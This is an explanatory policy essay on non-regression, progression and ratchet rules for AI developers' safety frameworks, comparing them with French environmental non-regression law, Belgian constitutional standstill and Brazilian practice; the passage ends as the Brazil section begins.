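# One-way rules for AI developers' safety commitments: non-regression, progression and ratchets

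## What a one-way rule is and why it is proposed for AI safety commitments

A one-way rule makes a commitment easier to tighten than to loosen. France has such a rule in its environmental law, the Paris Agreement has one for national climate pledges, and some trade treaties stop a government that has opened a market from closing it. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have published their own safety commitments and revised them as they saw fit, sometimes to promise less. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026), counts the lack of any "barrier to weakening commitments" among the main gaps in current law. Opponents of such a barrier argue that people in a young field need to be able to correct their mistakes, and that they promise less when they cannot take a promise back.

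### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

AI developers set out their safety commitments in safety frameworks, documents that describe how they will test their most capable models for catastrophic risk and what they will do about the results. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, set out the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), and Anthropic adopted the first framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares them clause by clause. All twelve frameworks include safeguards for released models, such as filters on dangerous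 requests. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight name conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

Most of them rest on the if-then commitment. If a model reaches a stated capability threshold, the developer must have stated safeguards in place, and it will delay release or further development until it does. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR design the idea and later joined Anthropic, worked through an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. In his example, a model reaches the threshold when it can coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and the model's help would give them roughly a 10 percent or better chance of success. The developer may release such a model only in a form that reliably keeps even a determined user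 from getting this advice. It may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not release the model or even keep it.

Nobody can test for that threshold directly, because the ideal experiment would have volunteers build and release a weapon. Developers use easier tests instead, such as questions about biology, and can leave a buffer by acting when a model comes near the threshold.

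Much of the appeal of if-then commitments is that they require little beyond testing until a model gets close to having dangerous abilities. Someone who expects those abilities next year can therefore sign the same commitment as someone who thinks they will never arrive.

Developers write and amend these documents themselves. METR collected the amendment clauses as they stood in late 2025. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer proposed changes and the board approved them, in consultation with a separate body of trustees. At OpenAI, an internal safety group recommended changes. Google DeepMind assigned the decision to its "appropriate corporate governance bodies". None of the three companies had a separate procedure for changes that loosened its framework rather than tightened it. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, was unusual in stating a reason for which it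 might loosen its framework. It might raise its threshold if public evidence showed that more capable models could spread freely without catastrophic risk. Its board would have to approve the change, with input from outside advisers.

Legislators have since set rules for the frameworks, which the companies still write themselves. California requires large developers to publish a framework and, within thirty days of any material change, to publish the new text with a justification. The European Union's code of practice requires signatories to send each update to the regulator. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of the frameworks and points out that neither regime makes the developer list every commitment that changed.

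### Four kinds of one-way rule

Let c(t) be the strictness of what a developer promises at time t, and p(t) the strictness of what it actually does. For example, if protection against model theft is rated in whole levels from 1 to 5, a developer might promise level 3 but operate at level 4, so c(t) = 3 and p(t) = 4.

| Rule | Condition on the next promise | Lowest next promise when c(t) = 3 and p(t) = 4 |
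|---|---|---|
| Non-regression (standstill) | c(t+1) ≥ c(t) | 3 |
| Progression duty | c(t+1) > c(t) | 4 |
| Automatic ratchet | c(t+1) ≥ max(c(t), p(t)) | 4 |
| Justified regression | c(t+1) ≥ c(t), unless the developer passes a stated test | 3, or lower if it passes |

Non-regression only forbids a developer from weakening its commitments. A progression duty also requires each new commitment to be stricter than the last, but the increases can be arbitrarily small. On a continuous scale, a developer could go from 3 to 3.1 to 3.11 to 3.111 for ever and never reach 3.2. The duty can't be met at the top of the scale, where no stricter commitment is possible.

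In this example, the automatic ratchet results in the same level as the progression duty, but for a different reason. Level 4 is now the minimum because the developer did it in practice, even though it never promised to. Such a rule gives companies a reason not to try out expensive safeguards, because they may have to keep them permanently.

How strict a justified-regression rule is depends on the test a developer must pass to weaken a commitment. The rule is a formality if any developer can pass, and it is equivalent to non-regression if none can.

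### Five choices in the design

A framework contains dozens of commitments (Zhu counted between 17 and 73 in the versions traced), and no single number summarizes them, which the notation obscures. Anyone drafting a one-way rule has to settle five things.

1. What the rule protects. A measure-level rule protects each commitment separately, so that c must not fall for any of them. An outcome-level rule protects the overall result, and a developer may then drop a filter if something else keeps the risk as low. That is more sensible on paper, but it needs a yardstick for overall risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve developers below 25 percent on defining how much risk they will accept.
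2. The baseline. It could be the last published version, the strictest version ever published, the position on a fixed date, or current practice. The last version is the obvious choice and the one most open to drift, because an auditor who reads only the current text takes every earlier unannounced change as the starting point.
3. The exceptions. METR suggested an escape clause in 2023 for a developer that believes its rivals' progress poses an unacceptable risk and has exhausted other ways to prevent it. Such a developer might carry on, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.
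4. Who judges whether a change is a loosening, and whether an exception applies. The candidates are the developer itself, an auditor, a regulator and a court.
5. What follows a breach. The range runs from embarrassment through fines to a court striking down the change. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, a sum that Gallagher sets beside OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. What would count as a violation remains unclear, according to Stelling and colleagues.

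### The case for asymmetry

The argument for treating loosening and tightening differently starts from timing. An if-then commitment requires almost nothing of a developer on the day it is signed and a great deal on the day a model reaches the threshold, so the wish to loosen it is strongest just when it is about to take effect. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a defence of the revision in which Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, describes this from inside the company. As Anthropic prepared for its higher thresholds, Karnofsky saw "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky, who led the revision and has no obvious reason to invent this pressure, does not think Anthropic gave in to it and made unreasonable calls.

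Competition makes the problem worse because when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a review of current AI governance. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026) was broadly favourable, but they still worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse.

The next premise is that developers may be unable to learn from some mistakes with AI. Aviation and other dangerous industries improved their safety rules by learning from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues argue that some harms from AI, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over an autonomous system, could be irreversible or global and leave no second attempt. Let q be the chance that a proposed loosening is a sound correction, L the harm from loosening wrongly, and K the harm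 from refusing wrongly. Loosening has the lower expected harm only if (1 − q)L < qK, which rearranges to q > L/(L + K). If the two harms are equal, the developer needs to be more than 50 percent sure that the loosening is sound. If L is nine times K, the developer needs to be more than 90 percent sure. A much larger L therefore justifies a demanding test for loosening, but it justifies an outright ban only if no realistic degree of confidence would be enough.

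The case for a one-way rule then depends on K, and defenders of flexibility do not accept that K is small. If a careful developer keeps a costly safeguard that its rivals lack, it may fall behind and leave the frontier to companies that care less about safety. METR raised this danger in its first proposal, and Anthropic relied on the same argument in 2026.

The last premise is that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer changed a commitment because it learned something or because the commitment was inconvenient. A developer that drops a useless test and one that drops an inconvenient test will both say that the science has moved on, and the company holds the evidence. Zhu found that 230 of 306 traced changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, and that weakenings went unannounced more often than strengthenings. If 173 newly added commitments are also counted,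 those 230 make up just under half of all changes. Neither share shows how many of the weakenings were good ideas, and outsiders would struggle to judge that. Still, this premise supports a one-way rule less strongly than proponents sometimes suggest. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each change and its direction, and a reader with that list and decent reasons for the changes could judge many of them on their merits without any one-way rule.

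### The case against

Developers have to guess when they write safety frameworks, because the frameworks cover models that do not exist yet. Karnofsky warned in the Carnegie Endowment primer that many current tests and safeguards might look ill-conceived after another year or two. Something like this happened with the thresholds. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models had come to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish. A threshold that seemed sharp in 2023 turned out to have a wide range in which it was unclear whether a model had crossed it, and a rule against changing the original wording would have preserved that ambiguity.

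Some early promises were probably mistakes from the start. Karnofsky says that the original targets were based on an abstract view of what would make risk low, with little attention to whether anyone could reach them. Anthropic cites the research institute RAND, which calls the highest level of protection against theft of model weights "currently not possible". Reachable targets can also be wrong. Karnofsky suspects that the emphasis on guarding weights drew effort away from duller, broader security work. A measure-level non-regression rule would have kept that effort on guarding weights.

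The pressure that Karnofsky describes is also a reason to doubt a one-way rule that covers only the written framework. It fell on the risk assessment because the policy attached a severe consequence to one particular finding. If a company cannot change the policy, the easiest way to avoid the consequence is to change the finding, and outsiders will have a harder time catching a generous reading of a test result than an edited paragraph. The rule could therefore lead companies to loosen their commitments where nobody sees it.

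A one-way rule may also make the first promise weaker. Karnofsky writes that the initial design would have been "far less ambitious" had it been clear that people would treat later loosening as dishonourable. This is one participant's recollection, offered while defending a loosening, which makes it somewhat weaker evidence. But governments behave similarly in trade treaties, where they often commit to less than they already do.

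Whether a one-way rule helps depends on how much loosening it prevents and how much it lowers the initial promise. Suppose a developer that is free to revise promises a level of protection c, then loosens it by d without good reason as the threshold approaches. Under a one-way rule, the same developer promises only c − s but keeps to it. When the dangerous model arrives, protection is c − d in the first case and c − s in the second, so the rule helps if s is smaller than d. This comparison slightly favours the rule because it leaves out the good an ambitious promise can do before the developer retreats from it. Karnofsky, for example, credits the old policy with getting Anthropic to build defences against misuse that it would not otherwise have built. For AI developers, there is some testimony that s is above zero and a published record from which to argue about d, but no one has measured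 either.

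## France: a statutory ban on weakening environmental protection

In August 2016 the French Parliament wrote a non-regression rule into the country's Environment Code. Judges have used it to annul government regulations, as recently as March 2026. But the rule could not stop Parliament from continuing to loosen environmental law by statute, because Parliament can override its own earlier statutes. Any body that tries to bind itself faces the same problem.

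### Prieur's argument for the principle

Michel Prieur, an emeritus professor of law at the University of Limoges, was an early advocate of the idea. In *Non-regression in environmental law* (2012), he argued that governments seldom admit to weakening environmental law because the public would object. Instead, they reduce the public's procedural rights and call it simplification, or they amend a technical rule until it no longer works. They can cite hard economic times and the large number of environmental standards as excuses. Prieur wanted a principle that judges could use against such changes.

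The main objection is democratic, since each Parliament may repeal what an earlier one enacted. Prieur quotes a 1793 draft declaration of rights that supports this objection: "a generation cannot subject future generations to its laws". Prieur argues that the same principle counts against repeal, because a Parliament that repeals environmental protection also binds later generations by leaving them a more degraded environment. This is a good reply where the damage lasts, since no later Parliament can bring back an extinct species. But the reply is weak where a rule protects very little, because keeping a useless rule for ever would constrain later generations without benefiting them.

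Prieur allows fairly wide exceptions so that governments can drop useless rules. States could remove a species from the restricted-trade list once it is no longer endangered, and a government could lift a ban on a pollutant once someone had shown it to be harmless. Anyone drafting a new rule would have to include a chapter in its impact study that used indicators of the state of the environment to show that the rule was not a regression. Prieur's proposal is therefore closer to a rule that permits justified regressions than to a strict standstill, and the government would have to prove the justification scientifically.

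Some of the supporting arguments are weaker. Prieur reasons that environmental treaties aim at improvement and therefore prohibit any contrary measure. But a government can aim at overall improvement and still weaken one protection to gain more elsewhere.

### From amendment to statute

The government's biodiversity bill of 2014 did not include the non-regression principle. Geneviève Gaillard, the deputy steering the bill, proposed it and then backed away, as López Ramón recounts in *La aceptación legislativa del principio de no regresión ambiental en Francia* (2016). The environment minister, Ségolène Royal, feared it would lead to lawsuits that blocked projects. In the Senate, Jean-Noël Cardoux called the principle perverse because it allowed no way back from a bad decision, and Michel Raison asked whether every environmental law was good by definition, so that its thresholds could only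 go up. Opponents in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, argued in an amendment that once species such as the wolf, the cormorant or the Canada goose had protection, nobody could revise that protection as knowledge or circumstances changed.

The lower house adopted the principle anyway in March 2016, through Gaillard's *Amendement n° 903* (2016), which required "constant improvement" without qualification. In June Gaillard added a reference to scientific and technical knowledge, which partly addressed the critics' objections. *Amendement n° CD114* (Pancher, Demilly and colleagues, 2016) proposed a three-year trial followed by an evaluation, but nobody moved it in committee.

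The principle in Article L. 110-1, II, 9° of the Environment Code requires the environmental protection provided by statutes and regulations to improve constantly, in light of current scientific and technical knowledge. Read literally, this is a progression duty that covers both statutes and regulations. In practice, the courts have enforced it only as a ban on weakening protection, and only against regulations.

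### Parliament stands outside its own rule

The French Constitution, which has included an Environment Charter since 2005, ranks above the statutes that Parliament passes. Statutes rank above regulations, which ministers issue as decrees and orders. The Constitutional Council checks statutes against the Constitution, and the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, checks regulations against statutes.

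Opposition members of both houses challenged the principle when they took the 2016 law to the Constitutional Council. They argued that it was either unconstitutional, because only the Constitution can bind Parliament, or an empty declaration with no place in a statute, because it bound no one in Parliament. The Council rejected both arguments in decision 2016-737 DC of 4 August 2016. According to the summary in the Sénat's *Décisions n° 2016-735 et 2016-737 DC du 4 août 2016* (2016), it held that the principle binds the government when it makes regulations, within the limits of the statutes that govern each field. The principle therefore had legal force without binding Parliament.

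Two years later a group of deputies tried to move the principle into the Environment Charter. As *Amendement n° CD26* (Lambert, Zulesi and colleagues, 2018) explains, a principle with the rank of a statute does not bind Parliament when it passes another statute. A committee adopted the amendment, but the constitutional reform it belonged to never passed. The sponsors expected the change to make Parliament assess and justify its choices better, but not to stop it from changing the law.

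The principle does not apply directly to individual decisions either. The Tribunal administratif de La Réunion (2017) held that nobody could invoke it directly against an animal park's operating permit, because a permit is not a regulation.

All this follows because a rule binds only bodies ranked below the one that made it. A statute can bind a minister, but a later statute has the same rank and overrides it where the two conflict. Likewise, if an AI company's board adopts a non-regression clause for its safety framework, the clause can restrain the company's managers, but the board can delete it at its next meeting. To bind the board too, the clause would have to come from a higher authority, such as a legislature, much as constitutions limit parliaments in Belgium and parts of Latin America.

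### How judges decide that protection has fallen

On 11 August 2016, three days after the biodiversity law, the government issued a decree that changed which projects need an environmental assessment. A local association challenged two entries in the decree's table, one on motor vehicle tracks and one on sports and leisure facilities. The Conseil d'État ruled on 8 December 2017 in *Fédération Allier Nature*, case no. 404391. In the table below, "screening" means that an environmental authority decides for each project whether it needs a full assessment.

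| Project | Before the decree | Under the decree | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor tracks of 4 hectares or more | Always assessed | Screening | Upheld |
| Motor tracks under 4 hectares | Screening | Exempt | Annulled |
| Facilities for more than 5,000 people | Always assessed | Screening | Upheld |
| Facilities for 1,001 to 5,000 people | Screening | Exempt | Annulled |

The judges found that moving from automatic assessment to screening was not a regression, because under either procedure a project likely to have significant effects on the environment must undergo an assessment. A complete exemption, however, would be lawful only if projects of that type, given their nature, size and location and the current state of knowledge, were unlikely to have such effects. Small tracks and mid-sized facilities could well have them, for example near vulnerable soils, plants or animals.

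The judges therefore struck the two size thresholds out of the table. This left the entries with no lower limit, so the rules the government had tried to loosen now covered even facilities for fewer than 1,000 people, which had been exempt before the decree.

The surviving half of the decree may still weaken protection, because screening, unlike automatic assessment, depends on the judgment of an official who may be busy or mistaken. The judges compared the legal duties under the two procedures but did not consider how many harmful projects screening would miss. A government can therefore use screening to reduce protection somewhat in practice without breaching the principle.

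The more recent case concerned artificial lakes dug for fishing, farming or recreation. Under an order of June 2021, a developer could put a lake in a wetland only if the lake helped to restore the wetland or met all three of the following conditions. The project had to serve a major public interest or bring benefits that outweighed those of preserving the wetland. There had to be no feasible alternative that was much better for the environment. The developer also had to take effective steps to reduce and offset the damage. In July 2024 the environment minister exempted lakes covering less than one hectare of wetland from these requirements.

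The Conseil d'État annulled the exemption on 2 March 2026, in *Société France Nature Environnement et autres* (2026). The court compared the two texts and found that some projects no longer had to meet conditions that had applied to them before. It then considered how much this mattered. Most bodies of water in France cover less than a hectare, according to the ministry's inventory, so the exemption could apply to a large share of projects. Flooding even part of a wetland can also damage how it works. The minister did not dispute that small wetlands shelter wildlife, filter water and soften floods, or that 41 percent of the country's main wetland sites had deteriorated between 2010 and 2020.

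The judges annulled the order because the government bore the burden of proof and had produced nothing to show that, given current science, the change would do no harm, or that other rules gave equivalent protection. This test is close to the one Prieur proposed. Under it, a government with poor evidence loses even if its change was harmless.

### Whether gains elsewhere can offset a loss

The minister had argued that other laws already protected wetlands. Prefects, who represent the state locally, can refuse individual projects, river basins have management plans, and special rules cover the most valuable sites. The judges were willing to consider these protections, so they do not forbid every weakening of a single regulation. But the protections did not cover all the wetlands that the change affected. The judges added that they had already been in force when the minister issued the 2021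 order. They were therefore part of the baseline, and a government cannot also count them as compensation for a later cut in protection.

On this reasoning, a substitute has to protect the same thing as the rule it replaces. A minister who loosened the rules on lakes and tightened those on factory smoke would presumably lose in court, even if overall protection improved. The 2017 ruling fits this reading. The decree covered many kinds of project, but the judges examined the two contested entries without asking whether the rest of the table had become stricter. French judges thus come close to a measure-level rule that allows a true replacement. Neither case involved a new safeguard meant to replace the old one, so it remains unclear how good a replacement would have to be.

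### Neonicotinoids before the Constitutional Council

The 2016 law that created the non-regression principle also banned neonicotinoids, a family of insecticides that harm bees and other pollinators. The ban took effect on 1 September 2018, with exceptions possible until 1 July 2020. Because the ban was in a statute, only Parliament could loosen it, and the principle does not bind Parliament. The legal disputes over these insecticides therefore depended on the Constitution.

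In 2016 the Constitutional Council upheld the ban against a challenge based on the freedom to conduct a business. It found that the ban was not manifestly disproportionate to the aims of protecting the environment and public health, and noted that companies could still make and export the products.

After aphids spread a virus through the sugar beet crop in 2020, Parliament let ministers authorise beet seed treated with neonicotinoids until July 2023. The Council upheld the law in decision 2020-809 DC of 10 December 2020. It applied Article 1 of the Environment Charter, which gives everyone the right to live in a balanced environment that respects health. The Council held that Parliament may limit this right for a reason of general interest if the limit is proportionate to the aim. The exemption met this test because it applied to one crop for a short period and permitted treated seed but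 no spraying.

The next attempt, a law named after the senator Laurent Duplomb, was broader. It would have let the government authorise acetamiprid, a neonicotinoid still legal elsewhere in the European Union. A petition against the law gathered more than 2.1 million signatures, according to *Censure de la loi Duplomb* (2025), a statement by the French human rights league (LDH). On 7 August 2025, in decision 2025-891 DC, the Council struck the clause down. It again relied on Article 1 of the Charter, as Jolivet and Hervé-Fournereau explain in *National Report on Recent Developments in Environmental Law* (2026), a survey of French law for the Avosetta group of environmental lawyers. This time Parliament had not limited the derogation to particular crops or to a transitional period, and had allowed spraying. The Council left most of the law in place, as the Ministère de l'Agriculture noted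 in *Décision du Conseil constitutionnel sur la PPL Duplomb* (2025).

Parliament tried again within a year, passing an emergency farm law on 21 July 2026 that allows two banned insecticides by derogation for certain crops (David, *Le Sénat approuve le projet de loi d'urgence agricole*, 2026). The ecology minister resigned the next day (Boursorama, *Loi d'urgence agricole*, 2026). On 14 August the Council upheld nearly the whole law, including the use of the two insecticides, acetamiprid and flupyradifurone, and the farm unions welcomed the decision (Jeunes Agriculteurs and FNSEA, *Loi d'urgence agricole*, 2026).

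The Charter thus delayed acetamiprid's return by about a year, and Parliament came back with a derogation for certain crops only. A justified-regression rule with a proportionality test can be expected to have roughly this effect, since Parliament can often pass the test by seeking a narrower derogation.

### What the principle has prevented

Jolivet and Hervé-Fournereau find that the decline in French environmental protection has accelerated since at least 2022 and intensified "to an unprecedented degree" in 2025 and the first months of 2026. Parliament changed the rules on protected species three times in 2025. It reduced the penalty for harming them without intent or gross negligence to a simple fine. It excused projects from seeking a special permit where the risk to a protected species is not "sufficiently established". It also made permits easier to get for farm reservoirs, by presuming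 that those meeting certain criteria serve a major public interest. Most of the changes the two scholars list weaken protection, though they mention a few modest gains, such as new legal recognition for hedgerows. They do not measure the overall level of protection.

The principle did not apply to those three changes because all of them were statutes. Their report also describes a regulation that loosened protection of the wolf. Since February 2026, livestock farmers who shoot wolves to defend their herds have had to report it, but they no longer need a permit or have to try protecting the herd first. In 2016, opponents of the principle had named the wolf as an animal whose protection would become irreversible. Ministers nevertheless loosened that protection by order, and an order, unlike a statute, can be challenged under the principle.

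However, the two Conseil d'État rulings preserved environmental assessments for small motor tracks and mid-sized sports facilities, and conditions on small lakes in wetlands. The conditions on lakes probably matter most, because small lakes are common. Ministers may also have dropped other regulations because their lawyers advised that they could breach the principle. Court records cannot show how often that happened, but the evaluation that Pancher and colleagues proposed in 2016 would have been a good opportunity to find out.

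Some of the weakening that judges prevent may happen through Parliament instead. The Conseil d'État acknowledged in its summary of the lakes ruling that another statute can override the principle. Three months later, Parliament was considering an article of the emergency farm bill that would exempt reservoirs of less than one hectare from non-regression. Tour du Valat's *Projet de Loi d'urgence pour la protection et la souveraineté agricoles* (2026), a note from a group of conservation organisations, warned that ministers could then bring back the rules that the judges had annulled. Going through Parliament still has some value. The minister needed only a signature to loosen the lake rules in 2024. Doing the same by statute requires a public debate and a recorded vote, and opponents can ask the Constitutional Council to review the result.

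## Belgium and Latin America: constitutional limits on weakening protection

Belgium's ban on weakening environmental protection comes from its Constitution, so it binds parliaments as well as ministers. In December 2025 the Constitutional Court used it to annul a Brussels law that would have allowed older, more polluting cars on the road for two more years. Despite the rule's usual name, standstill, a Belgian legislature may reduce protection slightly for any reason, but it needs a good reason to reduce it substantially. Judges in Brazil apply a similar principle, and have applied it much more strictly to a government council than to Congress.

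### A duty the Constitution does not mention

Article 23 of the Belgian Constitution gives everyone the right to a life in keeping with human dignity. It requires legislatures to guarantee a list of rights, including the protection of health and of a healthy environment. Judges have derived from it a "standstill" duty, meaning a duty not to move backwards, although the word does not appear in the article. Isabelle Hachez, a Brussels law professor who wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject, explains the reasoning in *Le principe de standstill en matière de droits fondamentaux* (2013). In her account, Article 23 gives the state a programme to carry out over time, which implies that the state may not work against it.

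By the same reasoning, Hachez thinks the duty not to retreat cannot be absolute, because a state's duty to realise these rights is itself limited by money and other interests. The Belgian Council of State, which advises on bills and also judges regulations, found a breach in 1999. The Constitutional Court, which judges statutes, did so in 2006.

Belgian standstill is a justified-regression rule. As the Constitutional Court now puts it, a legislature may not significantly reduce existing legal protection without reasonable justification. Judges therefore need to know what the earlier level of protection was, whether the reduction is significant, and whether the legislature had good enough reasons for it.

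Challengers must first show that the new law reduces protection. In a 2009 case, the Council of State told an environmental group to compare the old and new law point by point, so that judges could see any reduction and its size. The legislature must then give reasons for the reduction. Hachez thinks it should have discussed them while drafting the law, and should not be allowed to invent them in court.

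### A measure that fell: the Brussels low-emission zone

Brussels has banned the most polluting vehicles from almost the whole region since 2018, with restrictions that tighten every few years. The phase due on 1 January 2025 excluded, among others, Euro 5 diesel cars, mostly from 2011 to 2015, and Euro 2 petrol cars, from 1997 to 2000. In October 2024 the regional parliament tried to postpone this phase to 2027, but it drafted the law so poorly that it had no effect. A second law, in March 2025, granted the delay retroactively.

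Four associations and several residents challenged the second law. The Constitutional Court suspended it in September 2025, partly because of the medical file of a child with chronic asthma (Misonne, *Les arrêts de la Cour constitutionnelle sur la zone de basses émissions*, 2026). The court issued its full ruling on 11 December (*Arrêt n° 174/2025*, 2025).

The parliament's lawyers first disputed the baseline. They said nobody had enforced the 2025 phase, so the new law should be compared with the 2024 rules, which it kept unchanged. The judges disagreed. The 2024 law had failed to change the timetable, so the new phase had become law on 1 January 2025, regardless of what officials believed and told drivers.

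The Council of State had gone further when it advised on the bill. It considered a scheduled tightening part of the existing level of protection even before the date arrives, so postponing it is already a reduction. The Court did not have to settle that point, because the date had passed. The point would matter a good deal for AI developers, because their if-then commitments also take effect later. If a company withdraws a promised safeguard before any model reaches the threshold, it has loosened its framework on the Council's view but not on the parliament's.

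The lawyers argued that the loss of protection was not significant, because the delay was short, the earlier bans stayed in place and the city's air already met the European limits then in force. The judges gave more weight to an official evaluation of the zone, according to which the timetable had cut emissions of nitrogen oxides by 36 percent and of soot by 65 percent between 2018 and the end of 2023. The law would have readmitted vehicles up to 28 years old, and the oldest vehicles pollute most. The Court held that even two more years of their emissions could seriously harm people already made ill by polluted air.

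The parliament justified the delay mainly on social grounds, arguing that poorer households own most of the older cars and cannot afford to replace them. It offered no evidence of who owned the roughly 35,000 cars concerned, or of what it would cost to swap one for a second-hand car a few years newer. Drivers could already apply for exemptions or buy day passes. Poorer residents also suffer most from dirty air, so a delay for everyone would have hurt many of the people it was meant to help. A study cited by the parliament's side had recommended targeted measures, and put the share of households that both owned a car and lived in deprivation at 5.7 percent. Flanders had postponed its own restrictions and Wallonia had repealed its zone, but this did not strengthen the parliament's case.

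The judges said that they could not require a legislature to commission studies before it passes a law. But they could take the available studies into account, and the delay failed for lack of evidence. A legislature that wants its law to survive review will probably commission studies anyway. The delay might also have survived if it had been limited to poor households that depend on a car, since Misonne thinks the Court was troubled most by the measure's lack of targeting.

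The ruling had less effect in practice. At the end of March 2026 the ban was in force, but the responsible minister had promised that drivers would not receive the €350 fine until the region had a working system for issuing it (newmobility.news, *Still no LEZ fines in Brussels*, 2026). Flanders scrapped the stricter low-emission zone rules planned for 2026 in Antwerp and Ghent (newmobility.news, *Flemish government scraps stricter low-emission zones*, 2025). The Council of State also criticised that decision, finding a "significant deterioration" without adequate justification (The Brussels Times, *Council of State criticizes decision not to tighten LEZ zone*). Its opinion was advisory, however, and a government can ignore such advice until someone wins a court case.

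### A measure that survived: radiation from phone masts

In 2009, the Belgian Constitutional Court upheld Brussels' very strict limit on radiation from mobile phone masts as a legitimate precaution. The region later made the limit four times looser, and opponents challenged the change in court, relying on both standstill and the precautionary principle (Belgian Constitutional Court, 2016).

The Court upheld the looser limit. Luc Lavrysen, then the Court's president, discusses the judgment in a conference paper, *Environmental cases before the Belgian Constitutional Court* (2022). He writes that the change did not violate the precautionary principle because the parliament had done thorough research and consulted experts, and because the new limit was still about 50 times stricter than the one recommended by the international commission on this kind of radiation. The paper does not describe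 the standstill reasoning, but it does not list the judgment among the cases in which the Court found a breach of standstill.

The Brussels parliament had evidence for loosening the phone-mast limit fourfold but almost none for delaying the exhaust rules by two years, and the science on exhaust fumes is far more settled than the science on phone masts. Both differences probably counted in favour of the loosening, although it sounds more drastic than the delay.

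The region loosened the limits again in 2023 to accommodate 5G. The Belgian Constitutional Court (2024) found no breach of the precautionary principle, since the limits remained well below international and European recommendations. In the last step of the standstill test, it considered the reasons the legislature had prepared. The region wanted 5G without a large increase in the number of masts, and expected benefits for public transport and health care, among other things.

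### The "significant" threshold

Much depends on whether a reduction in protection is "significant", a term the judges have never defined with a number. In the lecture *Le principe de standstill*, Hachez (2012) complains that this threshold lets judges end a case too easily, just by saying that a reduction is not significant. Hachez would keep the threshold for laws that change how a right is protected, where it is hard to tell whether the new protection is weaker, but would require a legislature that removes a protection without replacing it to justify even a small reduction.

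That distinction is sensible and would suit safety frameworks. A developer needs some room for error when comparing a new filter with the one it replaces, but not when it deletes a filter outright. Belgian courts have not adopted the distinction, perhaps because they would then have to hear many cases about small cuts.

For years, the threshold and a light review of reasons left the rule fairly weak. Hachez counted no breaches between October 2006 and September 2011, although a list in the later talk includes one from January 2011. Findings of breach later became more common. Lavrysen counts nine environmental breaches by early 2022, six of them from 2019 onwards, though according to the paper standstill was not at stake in one of the nine.

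The planning law struck down in 2006 also appeared to conflict with European rules on environmental assessment. In 2016 the Court annulled a provision that made temporary environmental permits permanent without the assessment that European nature law requires. A reason that conflicts with European law cannot justify a significant reduction in protection, so standstill added little in such cases. The low-emission ruling is better evidence of what standstill can add, because the challengers relied on Article 23 alone, although the judges used European air standards as background.

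### Which earlier level counts

Judges need a baseline to identify a reduction in protection, and Belgian lawyers have argued over two. A fixed baseline is the law in force on the day the constitutional right took effect, which for Article 23 is 12 February 1994. A moving baseline also includes later improvements.

In April 2013, the Constitutional Court applied a fixed baseline to a case about course materials. Belgium's French-speaking community had required colleges to put these materials online and give printed copies to students with grants, but then cut back the right to free printed copies. The students relied on an international treaty that had bound Belgium since 21 July 1983. The court found no step backwards because colleges had no such duties in 1983. Hachez points out that college intranets did not exist then either. On this approach, a legislature can remove any protection it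 added after the baseline date without justifying the removal.

Three months later, in an environmental case under Article 23, the same Court compared the new law with one passed well after 1994. The low-emission ruling also used a later baseline, a timetable dating from 2018 and 2022. The challengers would have had no case under a 1994 baseline, because Brussels had no low-emission zone then.

If the baseline moves, courts must also decide whether to compare a new law with the one just before it or with the strictest there has ever been. Suppose protection stood at 60 in 1994 and had risen to 100 by 2010, and that judges treat any drop of more than 10 as significant. The legislature then cuts it to 94, to 88 and to 82. Compared with 1994, there has been no reduction. Compared with the law just before, each cut is only 6, so all three pass. Compared with the high point of 100, the second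 cut brings the total reduction to 12, so the legislature has to justify it.

Belgian judges compare a new law with the law in force just before it. Hachez would compare it with the highest level of protection ever reached, and likens the judges' approach to the fable of the frog that stays in slowly heated water until it boils. Small cuts that each stay under the threshold can add up to a large one, but Hachez's baseline has a drawback. If the highest level was a mistake, every later legislature has to justify departing from it, even one that is only finishing a sensible correction. A compromise would be to add up all cuts over a set period, say ten years, and apply the threshold to the total.

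Hachez thinks officials' actual practice should not set the baseline, though judges may consider it when they weigh the reasons for a cut. The low-emission ruling fits this view, because the judges counted the 2025 phase as part of the baseline even though officials had treated it as postponed. If the principle also holds in the other direction, an authority that does more than the law requires does not raise the legal minimum. Belgian standstill would then not be an automatic ratchet, and it would give nobody a reason to hold back from voluntary improvements.

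### Brazil: a bare repeal and a whole new code

Several Latin American countries have put non-regression into their own law. Prieur, who argued for the French principle partly from foreign examples, lists Ecuador's 2008 Constitution, a 2012 law of the Mexican state of Veracruz and a 2014 law of Paraguay in *Commentaire de Principe de Strasbourg no. 32 (iv)*, a 2023 note for GNHRE, a network of human rights and environmental lawyers. In Brazil, judges have inferred the principle from the constitutional right to a balanced environment, and two disputes before the Supreme Federal Court show how far they are willing to apply the principle.

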